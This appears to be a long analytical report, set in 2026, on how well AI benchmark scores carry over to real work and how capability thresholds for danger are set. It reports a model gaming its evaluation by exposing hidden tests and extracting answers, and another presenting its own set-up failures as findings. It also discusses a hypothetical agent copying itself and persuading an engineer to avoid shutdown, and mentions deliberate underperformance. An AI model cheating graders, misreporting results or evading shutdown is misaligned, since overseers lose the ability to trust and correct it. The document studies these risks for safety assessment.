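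These tasks require less common-sense reasoning than most work, because the instructions are complete and the agent seldom has to guess what somebody wanted. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Newsroom America reports that the models also fell short on the judgement tasks in the November update. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are far shorter on AI companies' own work.

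The measure tests general learning only to the extent that the agent has to find its way around unfamiliar code. Programming is also among the skills that developers train their models in most intensively, so a long horizon in it is largely evidence of skill in Chollet's sense and little evidence of how quickly the system would acquire another skill. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In video understanding, the time a task took humans predicted success so poorly that METR questioned whether a horizon was meaningful there. The measure doesn't test lasting learning at all, since every run starts afresh.

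Strategic awareness is also missing, and for the database agent this matters more than the length of the task. Starting a copy of itself on another machine might take a professional an hour. On the logistic curve, an agent with a horizon of 40 hours has a 96 per cent chance of completing an hour-long task of the kind METR sets. When the best horizons were a few minutes, the task's length was a reason to think the agent would probably fail. Now the engineer has to rely on differences between her server room and METR's tasks, mainly that she is present and can change the passwords.

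## Checking whether test results hold in ordinary work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that scores the result. An engineer's work in a server room has neither, and nor does most office work. Whether a score carries over to such work depends a great deal on how the work can be checked. A *verifiable task* is one whose result a machine can check quickly, such as code with tests or a formal proof. A *judgement task* is one whose result can be assessed only by asking an expert or waiting a long time, such as choosing which of two experiments to run. In late 2026 AI systems were far better at verifiable tasks than at judgement tasks, and people disagree about what that means.

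### Why checkable work improves first

Developers now train models for programming and mathematics largely by reinforcement learning, using a program that can mark a million answers overnight. When the task is choosing a new research direction, a person has to read every proposal and may not find out for a year whether it was any good. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, gives this difference as the reason reinforcement learning has worked so well for code and mathematics and is harder to apply elsewhere.

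A checker also helps once the agent is at work, because the agent can keep trying until something passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that succeeds only 1 per cent of the time has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. (Real attempts are less independent than this, as METR's repeated runs show, so the true gain is smaller.) Without a checker, the agent or its user has to pick the right answer out of the 300. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones:

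share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + f(1 − p))

With a perfect checker, f is zero and every accepted answer is right. If the checker accepts 5 per cent of the bad answers (f = 0.05), only 17 per cent of the accepted answers are right. The same model can therefore be excellent at one task and nearly useless at another that is no harder, because nobody can reliably recognise a good answer to the second.

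Most benchmarks consist of tasks with checkable answers because these are easy to mark. Naam points out that this favours clear-cut problems, even within computer science. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give two more reasons why scores overstate how useful models are. Designers often set the difficulty to distinguish new models from older ones rather than from people, and developers sometimes train models for the tests.

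A model can also fool the program that marks it. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests. In another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness, and Sol's horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted it:

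| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The lowest is the most useful to an employer, because code that passes the tests without doing the job is worse than code that visibly fails. It is less clear which figure to use for judging danger, because getting at a hidden test suite takes skill, and the database agent would need much the same skill to get past the engineer's controls.

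### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

Kinniment and colleagues included a few judgement tasks in METR's November study. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's own researchers scored the designs. Faisal reports that the staff found none of the designs good enough to use. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, when a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". The bar is evidently lower than METR would need in practice. The raters design evaluations for a living, so they were well qualified, but they all work for one organisation and may share its preferences.

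In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had run a similar test in September, using Opus 5.5 and LMCA, a dataset of conceptual arguments with ratings. A test like this is easy to run because a program can compare the model's ratings with the recorded ones. But the recorded ratings are opinions, so a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong.

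Weak judgement is easier to recognise in a whole project. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, and the model chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. It had just solved software tasks that no public model had solved before in METR's tests. A model like this can do excellent work towards a slightly wrong target, and a test that supplies the target will not detect the problem.

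*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement about AI safety research. Models chose between two proposals in each of 92 pairs, and the best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. In November Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and two others scored near chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

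With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent. The best model was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, especially as it was the best of several, and a score slightly below 50 needn't mean that a model is worse than chance at judging the pairs. The gap between the models and people is too large to dismiss as chance. But a score of 100 isn't a reasonable expectation if people match the labels only about three-quarters of the time.

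### Six models at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, which runs several of the benchmarks described earlier, also tests models on its own employees' work. In February its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand some of his tasks over to AI, which failed all of them, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. By October Epoch AI had expanded this into a collection of regular tasks in five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. The model has to gather the context and use the tools itself, and graders apply the standards they would apply to a colleague.

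Hong and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out on top, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They also say that a human employee who handed in any of this work would have had it rejected or sent back. The two statements are compatible because, as in *Continual Learning Exam*, one missed requirement spoils the whole task. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and the model has the same independent chance of meeting each:

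| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |

Real requirements differ in difficulty and are not independent, but the pattern is realistic. The average can rise for a long time while hardly any work becomes usable, and then a small further gain can make much of it usable. So an average of 65 per cent does not mean that Epoch AI is two-thirds of the way to automating these jobs, or that the remaining third will take long.

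The models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch AI's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one. GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a pilot experiment. It capped the length of answers so low that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. An experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up. Agents in the planning tests show the same weakness when they carry on because no error message appears.

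Fable 5.1 met the required standard on one task, usually producing an acceptable basic chart in one attempt, so Epoch AI removed that task from the test and partly automated the step in its daily work. This is reasonable, but the average now covers only work that models still fail at, and later averages will understate progress if Epoch AI keeps removing tasks.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried those two newer models and four others, and none met the employee standard either. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

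In scientific work, too, a model can do well on parts of a job but worse on the whole. On the AstaBench tests, updated in spring (Ai2, 2026), GPT-5.5 came within 5.1 points of Claude Opus 4.7 overall, at less than half the cost per problem. It scored well in coding, data analysis and understanding the literature, but was weaker at carrying out a piece of research from beginning to end.

### Horizons on employees' own tasks

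AI companies have the largest collections of ordinary work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern". This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that researchers' use of agents grew at every stage of their work between January and August, but that they seldom used agents for high-level planning.

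OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers where agents' performance remains uneven. OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on those in METR's original set. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs and finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

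Google published comparable data with its model Gemini 4 Argon, and Naam compared both companies' figures with what benchmarks would predict. He converted the models' ECI scores into METR-style time horizons and divided these by the horizons the companies had measured at 80 per cent success. The measured horizons are short, at about nine minutes for Google and 12 for OpenAI, or 16 for OpenAI in an adjusted figure that Faisal cites.

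| Source of the predicted 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Same models' benchmark scores | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Best model on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |

Naam himself lists three objections, including that ECI may be the wrong measure. His predicted hours are estimates derived from an index, not METR's measurements, so they carry the errors of both the index and the measurements. The ratio for OpenAI also quadruples when he uses the best model available anywhere instead of comparing like with like. The matched figures of 33 and 41 are fairer.

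Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam cannot rule this out because he has almost no data on its internal work. But a lead for Anthropic would not explain why OpenAI's and Google's models fall short of what *their own* scores predict. It would matter only if someone extended his conclusion to all AI companies.

Impossible tasks are the most interesting objection. Employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, for instance because the data doesn't exist. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If a share u of the tasks at every length is impossible, the agent's overall success rate is (1 − u) times its success rate on the others, so it has to be much more reliable on those to reach 80 per cent. With METR's logistic curve and a slope of 0.6, the effect on the measured horizons is as follows:

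| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of | 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5 | 1.5 |
| 19% | 32 | 1.7 |

If 20 per cent of requests are impossible, even an agent that completes all the others perfectly has no 80 per cent horizon. A fairly ordinary number of impossible requests could therefore produce most of Naam's gap without any weakness in the models.

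The 50 per cent horizon is a better basis for comparison because impossible tasks hardly affect it. OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50 per cent horizon on this work must be around two or three hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about a working week, which is 10 to 20 times as long. Even if nearly a fifth of the employees' tasks were impossible, a gap of roughly tenfold would remain. This calculation is rough because the two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same models, but it supports Naam's main point better than his own ratios do.

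The success rates in OpenAI's September data may overstate how well agents work without help. The Rundown AI notes that people had to intervene in more than half of the *successful* tasks of four to eight hours. It also notes that the charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the true success rate is lower if most of those tasks failed.

Naam's claim that the gap is growing is harder to assess. Faisal puts the increase since June at about threefold. But Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents more complex work over time. When people trust a new model with harder problems, its success rate will be lower than it would have been on easier ones, so the record will understate its improvement.

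### What the proofs of 2026 show

Mathematics has produced the strongest results on verifiable tasks. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Later that month, another proof showed that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong user djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

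Writing a long proof requires planning. The prover has to choose intermediate statements, try to prove them and often give up on them, and there are too many possible statements to try them all. Mathematicians would call the ability to choose well a matter of taste. If AI can choose well in number theory, the claim that it has no judgement of any kind is too strong.

But mathematics is an unusually easy setting for planning. A program such as Lean can check a formal step as soon as the agent writes it, so the agent gets an error message for every mistake, and the problem doesn't change while the agent works. The proofs are excellent evidence that systems can plan many steps ahead and change course when a check fails, but they don't show whether systems can notice a failure that nothing reports. Astra missed such a failure in Epoch AI's experiment.

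The proofs also show substantial learning within a project, since later steps have to build on earlier results that no textbook contains. They don't show that a system can learn from few examples, because its training covered much of the existing literature. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), the outside experts Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the proof but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it rests on. The proofs also don't require a system to remember anything after the project ends. People had stated these problems precisely and agreed on their importance long before any model attempted them.

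### A missing ability or a late one

One interpretation is that current systems lack judgement and that their training will not supply it. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards correct answers but does not reward considering whether a question is worth answering. The gap has also persisted through several generations of models. eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning* reports that in December 2025 GPT-5.2 solved 77 per cent of olympiad-style science questions but only 25 per cent of open-ended research tasks. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he was not surprised that models still fell short on open-ended work. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

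On the other reading, judgement improves along a similar curve but lags some way behind. In METR's design task, models went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year. In Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), agents must rewrite a real product's live collaboration system, which kept crashing and needed a new architecture because patches were no longer enough. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5, Opus 4.8 scored 63 and Fable 5 scored 91, while two senior engineers scored 89 and 96. The benchmark covers only one codebase and two people, and crashing software is easier to recognise as bad than a dull research idea. Still, until recently, choosing an architecture was a standard example of what only experienced engineers could do.

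Believers in short timelines also cite METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the assessment's central finding as being that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The finding is also compatible with both readings, since agents that only run experiments and write code could speed up research a great deal while people supply the judgement.

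If judgement is missing, scores on judgement tasks should stay flat while scores on verifiable tasks rise. If it only lags, they should rise too, after a delay. The results of METR's design task and Every's rewrite fit a lag, while those of the TASTE rerun fit missing judgement. The most likely explanation is that judgement is more than one ability. It seems to be improving in established crafts, where training data contains many good and bad examples and poor choices soon cause problems. There is much less sign of improvement in assessing new research. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, and he is probably right, given how few tasks and raters there are.

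### Deciding whether a result will carry over

Somebody who wants to know whether a test score holds for a particular job can compare the test with the job on these points:

1. How quickly a mistake shows. If the test reports every error and the job doesn't, the score is likely to be too high.
2. Who sets the target. A test that states exactly what to achieve leaves out the choice that Mythos 5 got wrong.
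3. How many attempts the job allows. An agent that needs 300 tries can prove a theorem but not negotiate a contract.
4. What counts as a pass. An average over requirements can look good when no piece of work is fit to use.
5. How the agent passed. Somebody should read a sample of the runs and look for cheating and for human help.
6. Whether the tasks are possible. A few people should attempt a sample of them, particularly if the result is an 80 per cent horizon.
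7. How far the graders agree. They should mark people's work along with the model's, without knowing which is which, and a model cannot be expected to agree with them more than they agree with each other.
8. How much practice the developer has given the model on tasks of this type. A small trial on the organisation's own unpublished work is the best protection.

The database agent's escape involves both kinds of task. Starting a copy on another machine is close to a verifiable task, because the agent can message the copy and see whether it replies. High programming scores probably carry over to that quite well. Persuading the engineer that the errors in the records are harmless is a judgement task. The agent may get only one attempt, and she has no reason to tell it that she isn't convinced.

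## Deciding when the abilities together amount to danger

These tests give separate results for common sense, learning, planning and task length. A tester has to combine them to judge whether a system is dangerous, and the same results can look reassuring or alarming depending on how the tester combines them. AI companies mostly avoid this problem by testing for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. They set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they commit to extra safeguards.

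### A profile of ten abilities

The best-known attempt to put general abilities on one scale is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test results rise and fall together in people and which now underlies most intelligence tests. Each ability earns up to 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as AGI.

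| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in two years, but neither model scored anything for storing long-term memories. The tasks for this ability include recalling an address the user gave earlier that day and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could reach 90 points and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores with the total.

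A total score is less informative for AI than for people. People who do well on one of these abilities tend to do well on the others, so their average is a rough guide to each ability. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, and no one could have predicted either result from its total of 57.

The weights are also poorly suited to judging danger. Common sense accounts for two points out of 100 and planning for one, the same as keeping a musical rhythm. Strategic awareness has no points of its own. GPT-5 earned the planning point, which covers tasks such as fitting three cities into a 14-day trip. It did not earn the adaptation point, which requires working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. These two points are the closest the profile comes to measuring flexible planning, so a system with no flexible planning could still score 98.

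Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, though they accept that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists further choices that the psychological theory doesn't settle, such as what memory a system may use during the test and whether showing an ability when prompted is enough.

The scores are now badly out of date. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' official page for the definition still covered only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the same table. A current model would surely do better at reasoning. Its memory score would depend on whether the grader allowed note-keeping, which could let an agent pass some of the memory tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and document searches as "capability contortions",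 workarounds that hide a missing ability. That view is reasonable for defining intelligence, but a workaround that helps a system cause harm is as dangerous as the real ability.

### Levels and a single index

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* compares AI with people skilled at each task. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that a "competent" AGI would match the 50th percentile of skilled people and an "expert" one the 90th, while superintelligent AI would beat everyone. To qualify for a level, a system has to reach it across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and evaluating its own work. The 2025 update still rated AI as "emerging", which is below "competent".

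This scale is useful for questions about jobs, since employers hire skilled people rather than random ones, but it can be misleading about danger. Carlsmith's conditions require a system to beat the best humans at only *some* tasks that bring power. A system that was superb at hacking but mediocre at most other things could therefore meet them while still counting as "emerging".

Counting passes has a similar weakness. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) finds no generally accepted test for AGI, but describes one by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage in which passing eight of ten tasks counts as strong evidence of generality. That rule allows any two failures, but an argument about danger depends heavily on which two tasks the system fails.

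Epoch AI uses item-response theory to combine benchmark results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no maximum. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, and its margin of error overlaps almost completely with that of Claude Fable 5.

A single index hides gaps even more than a total does, because lacking an ability that no benchmark covers doesn't lower a model's score. Index points also have no everyday meaning. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* tries to give them one by converting the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would raise it from 12 hours to 87. METR's November results put newer models at about a working week, so that estimate was probably too high.

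### Rules for combining scores

Suppose a system scores 0.95 for common-sense reasoning, 0.80 for flexible planning, 0.10 for lasting learning and 0.70 for strategic awareness, where 1 is the level of a capable adult. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to simple averages because they let strengths make up for severe weaknesses, and proposes a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

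Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. Lowering p gives weak scores more influence. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. As p goes to minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score.

| Rule | p | Result for 0.95, 0.80, 0.10 and 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.64 |
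| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.48 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.29 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.10 |

If every ability is necessary, the combined score should be the lowest of the individual scores. When a system lacks the lasting learning it needs to cause the harm, excellent common sense doesn't make up for it. Averaging the scores would still give the system some credit for common sense, whichever mean is used.

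The plain minimum assumes, however, that the harm requires the same level of every ability. If tᵢ is the level required of ability i, the system meets all the requirements when

min(s₁/t₁, s₂/t₂, …, sₙ/tₙ) ≥ 1

Suppose the harm requires 0.90 for common sense, 0.60 for planning, 0.05 for lasting learning and 0.80 for strategic awareness. The ratios of the system's scores to these required levels are then 1.06, 1.33, 2.00 and 0.88. Lasting learning has the lowest score but is twice as high as it needs to be, and only strategic awareness falls short, so a tester who tracked the lowest score would be tracking the wrong ability. This comparison is difficult to make in practice because nobody knows the required levels.

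If each of the four scores is the chance of getting through one step on a path to harm, the chance of completing the path is at most the lowest score, 0.10. If the steps are also independent, it is the product of the four scores, about 0.05. None of the averages gives this chance.

The result also changes if one ability can substitute for another. Suppose the system scores 0.65 at the same work when it uses notes and a long context in place of lasting learning. The tester should take the better of the two scores before applying the minimum:

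min(0.95, 0.80, max(0.10, 0.65), 0.70) = 0.65

The result has risen from 0.10 to 0.65, although the system hasn't changed. So it often matters more whether a substitute exists than how precisely anyone has measured the original ability. Notes would probably be enough for an agent that has to avoid a shutdown until Monday, but Patel's experience suggests they aren't enough for a video editor.

Carlsmith's conditions combine both operations, with each score again relative to the level required:

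min(planning, strategic awareness, max(hacking, persuasion, scientific research, …))

To be dangerous, a system needs both planning and strategic awareness, but it needs only one of the skills that bring power. A high score on one of those skills can therefore matter more than a rise in the average.

Zero scores cause a problem in Fourati's results for real models. GPT-5's memory score is zero, so the geometric mean of its profile is also zero. Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth and gets 16 per cent, but a floor of 1 per cent would have given about 39. The arbitrary floor also affects his preferred measure, which averages the results for every p from −1 to 1 and gives 7 per cent for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5. He cites GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 as support, but two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

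His thought experiment about a successor to GPT-5 is more useful. If its memory score rose from 0 to 3 points out of 10 and nothing else changed, the total would increase only from 57 to 60, but the geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54 per cent. A score that emphasises weaknesses can stay low for years while other abilities improve, then jump when the last gap closes. Anyone using such a score as a warning needs to watch the individual ability scores as well.

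### Testing for dangers directly

Evaluators can instead test directly for what people fear, without deciding which general abilities it requires. For example, they can build a small network and tell an agent to try to copy itself to another machine. Hendrycks and colleagues also define several dangerous types of AI separately from AGI, because these could arrive before it. One is "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence.

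Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, discuss deception, situational awareness, power seeking, autonomous replication and agency as dangerous capabilities. They say the list is incomplete and mention persuasion and writing malware as other candidates. The list also mixes abilities with tendencies, which belong in different terms of Balesni and colleagues' formula. A test of replication measures what a system can do, but power seeking also depends on what it is inclined to do.

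Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework. All three documents cover AI that does AI research, because such a system could help develop whatever abilities AI still lacks.

| Company and version | Threshold for AI research | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" | Speed of progress |
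| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | As useful to each researcher as "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Help to staff |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, sustained for several months | Ability of the system or speed of progress |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Able to "fully automate the work of any team of researchers" improving AI at Google, at similar cost | Replacement of staff |

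These thresholds differ widely. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress, while OpenAI's Critical level corresponds to a fivefold increase. A company could double its pace without replacing any research team with AI, and it would then cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

OpenAI applies the same two levels to biological, chemical and cyber dangers. Roughly, a High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical one could open new routes. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one. Google DeepMind also has a threshold for models with enough situational awareness and stealth that the company could not rule out, without extra monitoring, that they would undermine human control. This threshold is the closest of them all to the off-switch argument, and it is nearly a threshold for strategic awareness.

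### Anthropic's rule on doubled progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises Anthropic's rule as two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating that research, not from growth in computing power or other inputs.

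In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff on their use of models, but METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR had also found in earlier research that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. In its argument, Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully.

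In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a confidential version of the report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as less definite. The central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

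METR published its own assessment on 5 November and estimated that progress was about twice the earlier rate. A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

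The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the results:

| Estimate | Rate since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
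| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace, although the released models alone could be read that way.

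Anthropic said its redactions in METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason, since publishing methods for faster research would increase the danger that the rule addresses, but the redactions hide the best evidence on whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

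### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. Both could accept the figure of about 2 and still disagree, because the rule leaves several points undecided.

METR compares against the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but the rule refers to the *fastest sustained* rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's fastest earlier stretch was 20 per cent above that average, the factor of 1.9 falls to about 1.6. But if AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, the comparison rate is too high and the true factor is above 1.9.

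The rule also covers overall capabilities, while METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks. Performance on tasks that require judgement may have improved more slowly. No comparable index exists for those tasks, so Anthropic and its critics can each assume the rate of improvement that supports their position.

The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate by a factor of 1.8. This may not meet the condition if it is read strictly, but Cotra's summary of the condition requires only a plausible attribution.

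Cotra checks the result by asking how much AI must be helping individual researchers. She treats overall capability as the product of software improvements and training compute, so their growth rates add up. If gₛ is the earlier growth rate from software and g꜀ the one from compute, doubling the total while compute grows as before requires software progress to speed up by a factor of

(2(gₛ + g꜀) − g꜀) / gₛ = 2 + g꜀/gₛ

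If compute used to contribute 50% to 100% as much as software, this factor is between 2.5 and 3. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. She then assumes that research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so labour must increase by the square of the factor, or 4 to 9 times. Because good ideas get harder to find as research advances, she settles on about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because her estimate depends heavily on squaring the factor and METR had warned about staff surveys only months before.

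The rule's most important omission is that it doesn't specify how certain a company must be before it has to act. Taken at face value, the AECI interval implies a somewhat less than even chance that the true factor exceeds 2. A company that had promised to act at a 10 per cent chance would have to act now, while one that had promised to act only when the whole interval was above 2 could wait for an estimate of about 2.5. On the public evidence, nobody can say with confidence that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. But the rule also applies if Anthropic *expects* to reach that rate, and a company that tells investors it may imminently reach it is close to admitting that it expects to.

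### Missed dangers, false alarms and forecasts

An ability profile can miss a danger, as it did with GPT-5. The model scored 57 out of 100, apparently far from human level, yet OpenAI treated its reasoning version as High for biological and chemical risks. A model can help someone with a pathogen even if it can't remember last week's conversation. Profiles are better suited to assessing superhuman risk, where no human makes up for the abilities the system lacks.

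Direct tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought to list, including those that arise from a combination of ordinary skills. They can also miss a listed danger if the testers use a poor harness or the model deliberately underperforms. A threshold for research speed cannot detect a system that can already resist shutdown but does little to speed up research.

A profile's total can raise a false alarm just because a model has become better at music. The minimum rule would avoid that, but it may miss a real danger if its list includes an ability that the harm doesn't require. Companies that act when they *cannot rule out* a danger accept false alarms on purpose. This is usually the better mistake, because they can remove an unnecessary safeguard later.

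The single index has the clearest advantage for forecasting. It rose by 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, with several models in between, whereas the profile covers only two models. A yes-or-no threshold shows no progress until a model crosses it, although the underlying quantity may be measurable before then, as the speed of research at Anthropic is.

An index score alone cannot show when a particular danger begins, but testers could record the score of the first model that passes each test for a dangerous ability. If the first model to copy itself across a well-defended network scored 165, they would know to run that test on every model approaching 165. They would still need to run it on some lower-scoring models, in case one is unusually good at breaking into computers.

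## Working out what progress says about timelines

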